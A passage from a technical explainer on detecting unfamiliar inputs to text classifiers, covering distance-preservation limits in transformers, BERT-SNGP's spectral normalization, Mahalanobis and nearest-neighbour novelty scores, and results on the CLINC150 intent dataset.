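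With α = 0.95, twelve residual blocks already allow distances to collapse almost completely. BERT-base has 24, because each of its twelve layers has one residual branch for attention and another for a small feed-forward network.

| Limit α on each of 24 branches | Smallest factor | Largest factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 6 × 10⁻³² | 9 million |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 9.8 |
| 1/24 | 0.36 | 2.7 |

As in the last row, the factors stay near 0.37 and 2.7 when α is 1/n, however deep the network is. A useful guarantee is therefore possible in principle if each branch makes only a small change.

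Shrinkage does harm only when some directions shrink more than others, because multiplying all the embeddings by a constant would undo a uniform shrinkage. Suppose that every residual branch multiplies one coordinate by −0.95 and another by +0.95. After twelve blocks, differences in the first coordinate have shrunk to 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of their original size, and differences in the second have grown 3,000-fold. This network satisfies the theorem, but for practical purposes it has collapsed the first coordinate.

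That is a worst case, because every block has to squeeze the same direction as much as the limit allows. Training does encourage this kind of distortion, though. Liu and colleagues point out that a classifier drives its training loss towards zero by making its logits large, often by stretching the embedding space along the few directions that separate the classes. This makes the model very sensitive to those directions and comparatively insensitive to the rest.

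Measured distances can show where a real network falls within the permitted range. For many pairs of texts, one would divide the distance between their final embeddings by the distance between their inputs, then look at the smallest ratios before and after fine-tuning. A single tiny ratio rules out a useful lower bound, but no finite sample can prove that one exists. Novelty detection requires only that unfamiliar texts usually lie further from the training examples than familiar texts do, so it does not need a bound on every pair.

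### Where a transformer breaks the assumptions

For each token, an attention layer computes a score against every token in the text (the dot product of a query vector and a key vector), turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and returns a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021), Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

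An example with three one-dimensional tokens, at 0, t and −t, shows the cause. Suppose the query, key and value weights are all 1. For the token at 0, every score is zero, so the three attention weights are equal and the average is 0. If that token moves by a small amount ε, the scores of the other two become tε and −tε, the attention weights shift towards t, and the average moves by (1/3 + 2t²/3) × ε. This multiplier, the sensitivity, is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. It depends on the distance between the other two tokens, which limiting the query, key and value weights does not control. With all three lowered to 0.95, the sensitivity at t = 10 is still 57.

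Spectral normalization of the weight matrices therefore does not make an attention branch α-Lipschitz with α below 1. Kim and colleagues proposed an attention layer that scores tokens by the distance between them instead of their dot product. They proved an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant and used this bound to build an invertible attention layer for a character-level language model. BERT and the large language models that followed it use dot products.

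Layer normalization subtracts the mean of an embedding's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, usually followed by a learned scale and shift. This limits the size of embeddings, so attention inside a trained transformer has a finite, though possibly large, Lipschitz constant. But normalization also maps (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) to the same vector, (−1.22, 0, 1.22), which makes the lower bound zero. It can also stretch distances by a factor of more than a thousand. For example, (1, 1.001, 1.002) and (1.002, 1.001, 1) are 0.003 apart before normalization and 3.5 apart after it.

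BERT applies layer normalization after adding the skip connection and the branch, so a block computes norm(x + g(x)), which the theorem does not cover. Many later models normalize only the input to each branch, which leaves the skip connection intact. However, they usually normalize once more at the end, which removes the scale of the embedding.

The theorem requires input and output to have the same number of dimensions. Liu and colleagues cut sentences to at most 32 tokens in their BERT experiment, so the encoder works on up to 32 × 768 = 24,576 numbers. Pooling then reduces these to the 768 numbers in the vector of a special classification token at the start, and the classifier uses only that vector. Even if every block preserved distances perfectly, the guarantee would apply to all 32 vectors taken together, and the difference between two sentences could lie entirely in the 31 vectors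 that the classifier doesn't use.

**Discrete inputs.** A text has no coordinates until the model looks up a vector for each token, so the theorem's distance is between sequences of learned vectors. Fine-tuning can change those vectors, and therefore the distances between texts. Comparing sequences position by position can also place texts with the same meaning far apart. "Cancel my card" and "Please cancel my card" mean the same thing, but the extra word shifts every later word by one place, so the sequences differ at almost every position.

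### Which layer BERT-SNGP normalizes

The documents on BERT-SNGP seem inconsistent about where spectral normalization is applied. In their general advice, Liu and colleagues recommend a bound between 0.95 and 1 for dense layers, giving as examples "the intermediate and the output dense layers of a Transformer". Readers could easily infer that they normalized those layers in BERT. TensorFlow's BERT tutorial, however, loads the pretrained encoder unchanged and replaces only the classification head, which it says includes spectral normalization.

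In the paper's experiments, Liu and colleagues applied spectral normalization with a bound of 0.95 to the pooler, a single dense layer between the classification token's embedding and the GP head, and did not normalize the hidden transformer layers. The GP classification head in TensorFlow's *official/nlp/modeling/layers/cls_head.py* also applies spectral normalization only to the pooler, with a default bound of 0.99. In BERT-base, the pooler's weight matrix is one of 73 in the encoder and pooler and contains about half a percent of the model's parameters.

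The pooler computes tanh(Wx + b) and has no skip connection, so the theorem's lower bound does not apply to it. The cap only limits how far apart the pooled embeddings can be.

The cap may have even less effect than that, because the GP head can apply layer normalization to the pooled embedding before computing its cosines. Liu and colleagues used this option in all their 2020 experiments, and it is on by default in TensorFlow's head. Spectral normalization shrinks the whole matrix by one factor, and layer normalization divides out any common factor. If the pooler were just a matrix multiplication, the cap would therefore have no effect on the GP's input for any given set of weights.

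The tanh function and the bias b, which does not shrink, prevent exact cancellation. Tanh flattens large values. Inputs of 3 and 6 become 0.995 and 0.99999, so a gap of 3 shrinks to 0.005. Scaling the matrix down keeps more values on the steep part of the curve, where differences are better preserved. Spectral normalization could therefore help BERT-SNGP by keeping the pooler from saturating. It also changes the course of training, which could help too, but neither effect is the mechanism in the theorem.

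Liu and colleagues did not regularize the transformer layers because they found BERT's representation "already competent in preserving input distance" after pretraining to predict masked words. They add that further regularization might harm accuracy and calibration. The appendix reports no measured distances to support the first claim.

The reasoning is plausible up to a point, since a model that has to fill in missing words must keep a good deal of information about the words that remain. However, BERT learns this task at the masked positions. The classification token, which feeds the GP head, gets its direct training signal from a different task, judging whether two passages followed one another in the source. Pretraining also only sets the starting point. The tutorial's encoder remains trainable, and Liu and colleagues fine-tuned theirs for 40 epochs. During that fine-tuning, no constraint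 on the transformer layers prevented them from discarding information that the intent labels did not require.

BERT-SNGP is a pretrained encoder with a GP head and one capped layer. Its results can show whether that combination works, but they are not evidence that bi-Lipschitz constraints work in transformers. Liu and colleagues find it surprising that the benefits extend to text, where surface distance and distance in meaning differ so much. This is less surprising given that they never constrained the encoder to follow surface distance. They also note that spectral normalization, unlike pretraining, gives "a global guarantee in distance preservation" and needs no outside data. For BERT, they used pretraining and had no such guarantee.

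### Transformers trained under a Lipschitz bound

Capping the spectral norms of a trained model's layers is crude. If a pretrained matrix has a spectral norm of 3, a cap of 0.95 shrinks every weight in it to about a third of its value, and later layers no longer receive the kind of inputs they were trained on. Training with the cap from the start avoids this problem.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did so in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*, using methods they developed to keep weight matrices within fixed norms at every training step. Models trained with the Muon optimizer, whose updates have a controlled spectral norm, reached the same performance at a lower Lipschitz bound than models trained with the more common AdamW. Their models also trained without layer normalization, which removes one of the obstacles above.

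The tradeoff between accuracy and a small bound was severe for anything beyond a toy problem. A transformer with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, predicted 60% of next characters correctly with a bound of 2. The results for a transformer with 145 million parameters on internet text were as follows:

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tightly constrained | 10 | 21% |
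| Loosely constrained | 10²⁶⁴ | about 39% |
| Ordinary baseline | none | 39.4% |

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ rules out nothing that could happen in practice, so nobody could use it to certify good behaviour for the accurate model. The network's true sensitivity may be far lower, because the calculation multiplies worst cases layer by layer.

These are also only upper bounds, which help with stable training and resistance to adversarial inputs but do not by themselves prevent feature collapse. In a plain stack of 24 residual branches with equal limits, an overall upper factor of 10 would require α of about 0.1, and the theorem would then guarantee a useful lower factor of about 0.08. This suggests the limits a distance-preserving language model would need, and the drop from 39% to 21% suggests how much performance it might lose with present methods. Newhouse and colleagues did not test whether their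 constrained models better recognized unfamiliar text, so the benefit is unknown.

### Distinct embeddings can still be very close

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved that a transformer language model almost surely gives different prompts different embeddings, though this does not make the constraints above unnecessary. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six language models. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the model's internal embeddings.

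The proof holds two different prompts fixed and treats the difference between their final embeddings as a function of the model's weights. With the smooth components that these models use, this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Some choice of weights gives the two prompts different embeddings, so the set of weights that gives them the same embedding has no volume, and randomly drawn initial weights fall outside it with probability 1. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that a finite number of gradient-descent steps preserves this property.

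This is consistent with the example in which layer normalization merged (1, 2, 3) with (10, 20, 30). Some vectors merge, but there are only countably many prompts, and with generic weights no two of them produce vectors that merge.

The theorem doesn't specify how far apart the embeddings are. Dividing every embedding by a billion would leave them all distinct. If the length of prompts is limited, there are finitely many of them, so the smallest gap between two embeddings is greater than zero and a positive lower constant L₁ exists, but it could be as small as 10⁻³⁰. Suppose the weather classifier's embeddings of ordinary weather requests lie about 1 apart, and a request for a bank transfer lands 0.0001 from one of them. Because the model is injective, an algorithm working with enough precision could tell the two texts apart, but an ordinary distance score would still rate the bank transfer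 among the most familiar inputs.

Rounding weakens even the claim that different prompts get different embeddings, because the proof assumes exact real numbers. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 numbers per embedding, so in 16-bit arithmetic it can represent at most 2¹²²⁸⁸ different vectors. With its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are more possible prompts of 787 tokens than that, and the model accepts up to 1,024 tokens, so some prompts must share a final embedding. Almost all prompts of that length would be gibberish, so a search over real text may not find any that share one.

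Injectivity also gives paraphrases distinct embeddings, so a distinct embedding doesn't show that a text is novel. A detector needs the gap between unfamiliar and familiar texts to be large compared with the gaps among familiar texts. This comparison depends on direction as well as distance. If the bank transfer differs from weather requests by 0.0001 in a direction in which they vary by only 0.000001, the difference is a hundred times their usual variation, and a score that divides the difference in each direction by the familiar texts' spread in that direction can detect it.

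## How do Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores measure novelty?

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an embedding lies from a reference mean, in units of the reference set's spread in each direction. Nearest-neighbour scores use the embedding's distance to individual reference examples. Neither method requires retraining the model.

### From embeddings to a decision

The usual procedure has five steps.

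1. Run every reference text through the model and keep one embedding hᵢ for each.
2. Average the embeddings of each class j to get its mean, μⱼ.
3. Subtract from each embedding the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix S from all the differences. S records how much embeddings vary around their class means, and all classes share it.
4. Score a new text with embedding h by its squared distance to the nearest class mean, using the formula below.
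5. Flag the text if its score exceeds a threshold, usually the value below which 95% of held-out in-distribution texts fall.

M(x) = minⱼ (h − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μⱼ)

Suppose a class in two dimensions has its mean at (0, 0), a variance of 4 along the first axis, a variance of 0.04 along the second, and no correlation. The point (3, 0) scores 3²/4 = 2.25, and the point (0, 1) scores 1²/0.04 = 25. The first point is three times as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but it is only 1.5 standard deviations away, while the second is 5. If the class is normally distributed, about a third of its members score above 2.25 and fewer than four in a million score above 25. A detector using the 95% threshold of 5.99 would accept the first point and flag the second.

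The score is closely related to the softmax classifier. If every class is a normal distribution with covariance S, the log-probability of h under class j is, apart from a constant,

−½ hᵀS⁻¹h + μⱼᵀS⁻¹h − ½ μⱼᵀS⁻¹μⱼ

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining terms are linear in h, as in an ordinary output layer. The Mahalanobis score keeps the first term, which grows with the square of h and makes a distant embedding improbable under every class.

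A deviation in a single direction is harder to detect when there are many dimensions. With 768 dimensions and a perfectly known covariance, a familiar text scores 768 on average, with a standard deviation of 39, and the 95% threshold is about 834. A text that is 5 standard deviations out in one direction and ordinary in the rest scores about 792, so the detector classifies it as familiar.

### Which directions carry the signal?

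The principal components of a reference set are perpendicular directions, ordered from the largest variance to the smallest. If yᵢ is an embedding's offset from the class mean along direction i, and σᵢ² is the reference variance there, then

M = y₁²/σ₁² + y₂²/σ₂² + …

Each direction in the embedding adds 1 on average to a familiar input's Mahalanobis score, even if familiar inputs vary little along it. In a 512-dimensional embedding, the nine directions of largest variance therefore contribute less than 2% of that score on average.

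In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) tested which directions in feature space matter for detecting OOD inputs. They used a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD inputs.

| Directions used | AUROC for house numbers | Classification accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 9 | 0.881 | 94.1% |
| 10 to 512 | 0.941 | 20.5% |
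| All 512 | 0.939 | 94.1% |

The first nine directions hold about 70% of the variance and nearly everything needed for classification, yet the other 503 detect house numbers better. The accuracy figures come from an analysis that did not subtract class means, so its directions differ somewhat. The other 503 probably do better because familiar photographs barely vary along directions the classifier doesn't need, while training doesn't control where unfamiliar photographs fall along them. Mahalanobis distance divides by these tiny variances, so even a small deviation counts heavily. Euclidean distance, which doesn't divide by the variances, reached only 0.893.

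Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found the opposite pattern on a harder problem. Their network had learned the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, and the OOD inputs were CIFAR-10 photographs, which look similar but show other kinds of object. The two sets differed almost entirely along the 120 directions of largest variance, and the rest mostly added noise. Using all directions gave an AUROC of 0.750. Using only the top 76 raised it to 0.797, and using only low-variance directions lowered it.

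Results on text show that low-variance directions can reveal near cases as well as far ones. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with more varied pretraining data. They used CLINC150, a collection of requests with 150 known intents and a set of unsupported ones. After fine-tuning, the class means were almost equally long and nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0 between them. Known requests had an average cosine of 0.96 with their class means, so they lay close to a subspace of about 150 dimensions. The unsupported requests, many of them similar to known ones, stood out in the low-variance directions beyond the 150th. This pattern was absent before fine-tuning.

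*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) found similar variety among image models. Some detected best with only a few high-variance directions, others needed most of the directions, and one did best with mainly low-variance ones. A developer who discards directions without testing the model may therefore lose the ones that detection depends on.

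### Other scores and their assumptions

In the table, μ₀ and S₀ are the mean and covariance of the whole reference set, ignoring class. The vector z is an embedding rescaled to length 1, and z₍ₖ₎ is its k-th nearest neighbour among the rescaled reference embeddings.

| Score | Formula | Works best if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class-wise Mahalanobis | minⱼ (h − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μⱼ) | Each class is normally distributed, with the same covariance |
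| Marginal Mahalanobis | M₀(x) = (h − μ₀)ᵀ S₀⁻¹ (h − μ₀) | The whole reference set is one normal distribution |
| Relative Mahalanobis | M(x) − M₀(x) | Novelty shows in the directions that separate the classes |
| Nearest neighbour | ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖ | Familiar texts have at least k close neighbours |
| Cosine | 1 − maxⱼ cos(h, μⱼ) | Only an embedding's direction matters, and each class points one way |

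The **marginal** version needs no class labels. Kamoi and Kobayashi, who proposed it, found that it and the class-wise score both reached 0.939 in detecting house numbers. Podolskiy and colleagues found that reducing the training data affected it less than the class-wise score, which is plausible because it estimates one mean instead of 150.

The marginal score can rate empty space between classes as familiar. If two classes are centred at −5 and 5 on a line, each with a variance of 1, the whole set has a variance of 26. The centre of each class then has a marginal score of 25/26 ≈ 0.96, while the empty midpoint scores 0, the most familiar score possible. The class-wise score of the midpoint is 25. When Ren and colleagues used the marginal score to separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.529, close to guessing.

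The relative score subtracts the marginal score from the class-wise score, which removes noise from directions unrelated to the classes. Along such a direction, all class means coincide, so S and S₀ agree and an embedding's offset adds the same amount to both scores. Along a direction that separates the classes, S₀ also includes the spread between class means and is much larger than S, so the subtraction leaves most of the class-wise term.

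Ren and colleagues showed the effect in a simulation with 1,024 dimensions. Two known classes had means of −1 and 1 in the first dimension, the novel inputs had means of −3 and 3, and the standard deviation was 0.25. The other dimensions contained only noise. A novel input was typically 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which added 64 to its score, but the noise dimensions made scores vary by about 45. The plain score had an AUROC of 0.831. After subtraction, familiar inputs averaged about 0 and novel ones about 56, with almost no noise, and the AUROC was 1.

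The subtraction also helped with real embeddings. For BERT without fine-tuning, it raised the AUROC on CLINC150 from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning, the two scores had nearly equal AUROCs, at 0.979 and 0.976. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the features that known and unknown requests share, which leaves little to subtract. The relative score was steadier during training. In a network that classified gene sequences, the plain score's AUROC fell from 0.662 at step 50,000 to 0.531 at step 500,000, although classification accuracy improved. The relative score's AUROC rose with accuracy and then levelled off.

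The same cancellation can remove a real signal. If an input is unusual only along a direction in which the classes do not differ, its relative score stays near that of a familiar input. This may be one reason the subtraction sometimes makes detection worse. When Müller and Hein (2025) tested 44 image models in *Mahalanobis++*, the subtraction raised the average FPR95 of one of them, a ResNet-50, from 49.5% to 62.5%, though it lowered the average across all models slightly, from 42.5% to 41.8%. With only one class, the relative score is always zero, so a reference set without classes needs a separate background set.

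In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) proposed the nearest-neighbour score because the embeddings of each class in their image classifier failed a statistical test for normality. The score requires no covariance matrix or labels, but the detector has to store the reference embeddings. Embeddings of 15,000 texts, with 768 numbers each, take up about 46 megabytes.

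The nearest-neighbour score can rank the two points of the worked example correctly without estimating any variances. With 1,000 reference points and no rescaling to length 1, the tenth-closest neighbour of (3, 0) is typically about 0.2 away and that of (0, 1) about 0.7. In many dimensions, however, the score can miss deviations along low-variance directions because they add little to the distance between two embeddings.

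The right value of k depends on the data. With k = 1, a single mislabelled or stray reference text can make a novel input look familiar. If k is larger than the number of examples in a class, even a typical member's k-th neighbour belongs to another class. Sun and colleagues chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100 from values between 1 and 5,000. A k of 200 would be too large for CLINC150, which has about 100 training requests per intent.

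On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 29.2% for nearest neighbours and 37.9% for the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score had the lower FPR95 on three of the five OOD sets, including house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%), but on one set of scenes its FPR95 was 83.5%, against 47.8% for nearest neighbours.

Neither score is consistently better on text either. Uppaal and colleagues compared them on RoBERTa without fine-tuning. The Mahalanobis score did better when the OOD texts were film reviews from another source, with an FPR95 of 0.4% against 21.0% for the nearest-neighbour score. On news items about unseen topics, the nearest-neighbour score had the higher AUROC, 0.816 against 0.550. One would expect this pattern if differences of source appear in low-variance directions and differences of topic in high-variance ones, but Uppaal and colleagues did not test that explanation.

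The choice of score may matter less with stronger models. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) compared the marginal Mahalanobis score with a more elaborate detector that measures local structure in the embeddings. With film reviews as the reference set, the AUROCs were 0.939 and 0.764, respectively, for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model, and 0.951 and 0.949 for the 4-billion-parameter version.

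**Cosine.** For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine, so a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of 0.447. The nearest-neighbour score above therefore gives the same ranking as the cosine with the k-th neighbour. The cosine score in the table compares a text with class means instead, which needs less storage. It suits embeddings like those of the fine-tuned RoBERTa, where each class clusters around its own direction.

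### The variance of a GP head is a Mahalanobis distance

A Gaussian-process head appears to work quite differently, but its variance has the same form. With random features, the kernel value between two embeddings is the dot product of their feature vectors φ. Let Φ be the matrix whose N rows are the feature vectors of the training examples. Then K is ΦΦᵀ, k\* is Φφ, and the variance formula for regression becomes

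φᵀφ − φᵀΦᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + τI)⁻¹Φφ = τ φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + τI)⁻¹φ

by a standard matrix identity. The factor τ in front is the same for all inputs, so it does not affect their ranking. The matrix ΦᵀΦ is N times Q, the average of φᵢφᵢᵀ over the training examples. Q is a covariance matrix computed around the origin instead of the mean. Therefore

φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + τI)⁻¹φ = (1/N) φᵀ(Q + (τ/N) I)⁻¹φ

This is a squared Mahalanobis distance from the origin, with a small constant added to every variance. Barkley and colleagues add the same kind of constant, λI, to the covariance in their marginal score. If we replace h with φ, μ₀ with zero and λ with τ/N, their score becomes the GP variance, apart from the factor 1/N.

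All the feature vectors have a length of about 1, so they are about equally far from the origin in ordinary distance and differ mainly in direction. Q is large in directions where many training vectors point, so the variance is small for a familiar input, whose feature vector points in such a direction. The variance is larger for a novel input because few or no training vectors point the same way as its feature vector.

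The two families therefore differ chiefly in three respects.

- **Features.** The Mahalanobis score uses the embedding itself and grows with the square of the distance, without limit. The GP variance uses cosines of the embedding and levels off.
- **Weighting.** The Mahalanobis score counts all reference examples equally. In a classifier, the GP head gives little weight to those the model is sure of.
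- **Training.** Gradient descent adjusts the hidden layers to the GP head as both learn. A Mahalanobis score comes afterwards and leaves the model as it is.

### Uneven embeddings

Embeddings can lie in a narrow cone and point in nearly the same direction. Suppose every embedding is the sum of a common vector of length 10 and a part of length 1 that depends on the text and is perpendicular to the common vector. Two texts whose own parts are perpendicular have a cosine of 0.990, and two whose own parts are opposite have a cosine of 0.980. Subtracting the common vector first changes these cosines to 0 and −1. Mahalanobis scores already subtract a mean, so a common vector has no effect on them.

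A few coordinates with large spread can also dominate the distance between texts. If one of 768 coordinates has a standard deviation of 50 and the others have 1, that coordinate accounts for about 77% of the average squared distance between two texts. Euclidean and cosine scores then depend mostly on that coordinate. The Mahalanobis score divides each coordinate by its own spread, so the large one no longer dominates.

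Multiplying every embedding by the same invertible matrix leaves the Mahalanobis score unchanged, because the covariance changes to match. A linear layer can therefore shrink some direction to a thousandth of its size without harming the score, provided the computer's arithmetic is precise enough. For the same reason, rescaling a linear layer by spectral normalization does not improve the score.

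Results on BERT suggest that uneven geometry matters in practice. Barkley and colleagues reproduce earlier figures for CLINC150, computed from all twelve layers of the model without fine-tuning. Euclidean distance to the class means had an AUROC of 0.553, compared with 0.767 for the Mahalanobis score.

The Mahalanobis score doesn't correct for differences in length between individual embeddings. If embeddings in 1,000 dimensions were normally distributed around class means, those of one class would usually have almost the same length. Müller and Hein found that in many image models the lengths vary far more, both within and between classes. Longer embeddings therefore get higher scores even when the image is familiar, and OOD images with short embeddings can be mistaken for familiar ones. Single-colour images often have short embeddings, which helps explain why the plain score can miss even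 these.

Mahalanobis++ divides every embedding by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the score. This reduced the average FPR95 across the 44 models from 42.5% to 34.9%. For SwinV2-B, the number of simple artificial image sets that the detector failed to catch fell from 10 of 17 to none. Three models did not improve. Two of them were trained with a recipe that already produced well-behaved lengths, and for one of these two the FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3%.

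Müller and Hein did not test any language models. Layer normalization gives all token embeddings the same length, but the learned scale and shift that follow can make the lengths vary again, as can averaging over tokens. Whether Mahalanobis++ helps on text therefore depends on the model and on how one extracts the embedding.

Janiak and colleagues made the correction adjustable by dividing each embedding by its length raised to a power β. Setting β to 0 leaves the embeddings unchanged, and setting it to 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best value varied widely between image models and datasets. They chose β from the geometry of the in-distribution embeddings alone, which typically worked better than fixing it at 0 or 1.

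### Which layer, and which vector?

Novelty scores for classifiers usually use the embedding just before the output layer, but in a model without fine-tuning the last layer can be a poor choice. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, fitted a normal distribution to the token embeddings at each layer of three pretrained models. They then scored 67,000 pairs of one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence, and counted a pair as correct if the unacceptable sentence had the higher score. Of the 12 layers in each model, the best was the 9th in BERT, the 11th in RoBERTa and the 6th in XLNet. Accuracy dropped sharply at the last layer in all three, probably because that layer specializes in predicting masked words.

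The layer also determines which kinds of oddity raise the score. In the lower layers, the score mostly followed how rare a word was. In RoBERTa, inflection errors such as "the boy eat the sandwich" raised the score at earlier layers than mismatched meanings such as "the house eats the sandwich". Well-formed but implausible sentences, such as "the customer served the waitress", did not raise it at any layer. These are all oddities within single sentences, so the best layer for recognizing an unfamiliar topic could be different.

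A detector also needs a rule for turning many token embeddings into one score.

- **The first token.** Uppaal and colleagues used the embedding of the token that marks the start of the text, from the second-to-last layer. It ignores whatever the model has not passed on to that position.
- **The mean of all tokens.** Barkley and colleagues averaged the token embeddings. With BERT, this and a marginal score on one layer reached 0.791 on CLINC150, slightly more than the class-wise score on twelve layers, though several things differ between the two set-ups. In an average over twenty tokens, one odd word counts for only a twentieth, and averages over very short texts are unstable.
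- **A sum of token scores.** Li and colleagues scored each token and added up the results. A sentence of thirty tokens then scores about twice as high as one of fifteen. This does little harm when the two sentences in a pair have similar lengths, but a novelty detector would flag long texts.

### Too few examples for the dimension

A covariance matrix for 768 dimensions contains 295,296 separate values. With 768 or fewer reference texts, it has no inverse, and with somewhat more, the inverse exists but is unreliable. The matrix overfits the reference texts, so new texts from the same distribution look further away than they are. If the embeddings are normally distributed with known means, the average score of a new text from the same distribution is D × N / (N − D − 1), where D is the number of dimensions and N is the number of reference texts.

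| Reference texts | Average score of the reference texts | Average score of new familiar texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 768 | 3,325 |
| 2,000 | 768 | 1,248 |
| 15,000 | 768 | 810 |

With 1,000 reference texts, a threshold set on those same texts would reject nearly every new text. Setting it on held-out texts corrects the threshold but not the ranking, because errors in the estimated covariance matrix distort some directions more than others. The lowest estimated variances are often too low, and the score gives the most weight to the directions that have them.

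With too few examples, the Mahalanobis score can do no better than chance at detecting outliers. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, simulated two normally distributed classes in 2,000 dimensions. With 1,000 examples per class, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of about 0.5 for nearby outliers, while a method that compares how crowded neighbouring points are stayed above 0.8. With 10,000 examples per class, the Mahalanobis score came close to that method.

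Li and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving at about 1,000 sentences. Their sentences averaged 15 tokens and each token supplied an embedding, so the estimate used about 15,000 vectors, or 20 per dimension. A detector that uses one embedding per text would need about 15,000 texts to reach the same ratio.

The first remedy is to share one covariance matrix among the classes. CLINC150 has about 15,000 training requests in total but only about 100 per intent, far too few to estimate separate matrices. The second remedy is to add a constant λ to every variance, as Barkley and colleagues do. Covariance shrinkage is similar but also scales down the original matrix. Both adding λ and shrinkage prevent any variance from being close to zero, but they also reduce the weight of low-variance directions. The two points from the worked example show how large this reduction can be.

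| λ | Score of (3, 0) | Score of (0, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.25 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 7.14 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.96 |

At λ = 1 the order has reversed, and as λ grows further the ranking approaches that of Euclidean distance.

A more drastic remedy is to keep only the leading principal components, which discards the directions with the least reliable variances. This helped Ren and colleagues with CIFAR-100, but it would have removed the best signal for detecting house numbers in Kamoi and Kobayashi's test. Another option is to ignore correlations and estimate only the variance of each of the 768 coordinates. Maciejewski and colleagues compared this with shared and separate covariance matrices on image classifiers, and none was best in every case. They also tried an estimator designed to resist outliers, but in high dimensions it gave new points from the training distribution even larger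 distances than the ordinary estimate did.

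## How well do these methods catch unknown requests in intent classification?

Intent classification, the weather chatbot's task, means matching what a user types to one of the actions the software supports. CLINC150 is the standard test of whether a classifier also recognizes requests the software does not support. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues introduced it in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019). It has 23,700 short requests written by crowd workers. Of these, 22,500 belong to 150 intents in ten domains, such as banking and travel, and 1,200 are out of scope, the field's usual term for OOD requests.

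| | Training | Validation | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each intent | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| All 150 intents | 15,000 | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Out of scope | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

Later papers describe the dataset differently. In 2022, Liu and colleagues reported 150 training sentences per intent, which is the total across all three splits, and 1,500 out-of-scope requests, 300 more than the dataset contains. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) moves all 1,200 out-of-scope requests into the test set. Such changes can affect AUPR, which depends on the share of out-of-scope requests in the test set. That share is 18% in the standard test set, so random guessing gives an AUPR of about 0.18.

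Some out-of-scope requests are workers' failed attempts to write a request for one of the 150 intents. Workers wrote others in response to prompts based on topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. They resemble the supported requests in style, for example "how are my sports teams doing". Only about 69% of the requests written for those prompts were out of scope, so the labels depend on careful checking by people who know all 150 intents.

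In the first experiments, a fine-tuned BERT classified 96% of supported requests correctly, but a threshold on its maximum softmax probability caught only 52% of out-of-scope ones. This is probably partly because Larson and colleagues chose the threshold that scored best overall on a validation set with 30 supported requests for every out-of-scope one, which favours accepting doubtful requests. BERT trained with out-of-scope requests as a 151st class caught 40% of them with 100 out-of-scope training examples and 59% with 250.

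### The SNGP ablation on BERT

Liu and colleagues trained BERT-base on the supported requests only and used the maximum softmax probability as the detection score throughout. Their averages over ten training runs were:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AUPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain BERT | 96.5% | 0.024 | 0.897 | 0.757 |
| Spectral normalization only | 95.4% | 0.037 | 0.922 | 0.733 |
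| GP head only | 95.9% | 0.075 | 0.941 | 0.831 |
| Both (SNGP) | 96.6% | 0.014 | 0.969 | 0.880 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96.1% | 0.021 | 0.938 | 0.799 |
| Ensemble of plain models | 97.5% | 0.013 | 0.964 | 0.862 |
| Ensemble of SNGP models | 97.4% | 0.009 | 0.973 | 0.910 |

A single SNGP model detected unknown requests slightly better than the ensemble of plain models, but the AUROC difference of 0.005 is smaller than the reported variation of 0.01.

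Spectral normalization appears to matter much more for intent classification than for images. Adding it to the GP head raised AUROC by 0.028 and AUPR by 0.049, and cut the calibration error from 0.075 to 0.014. On CIFAR-10, adding it to the GP head neither improved OOD detection nor changed the calibration error. But without the GP head, spectral normalization lowered BERT's accuracy and AUPR.

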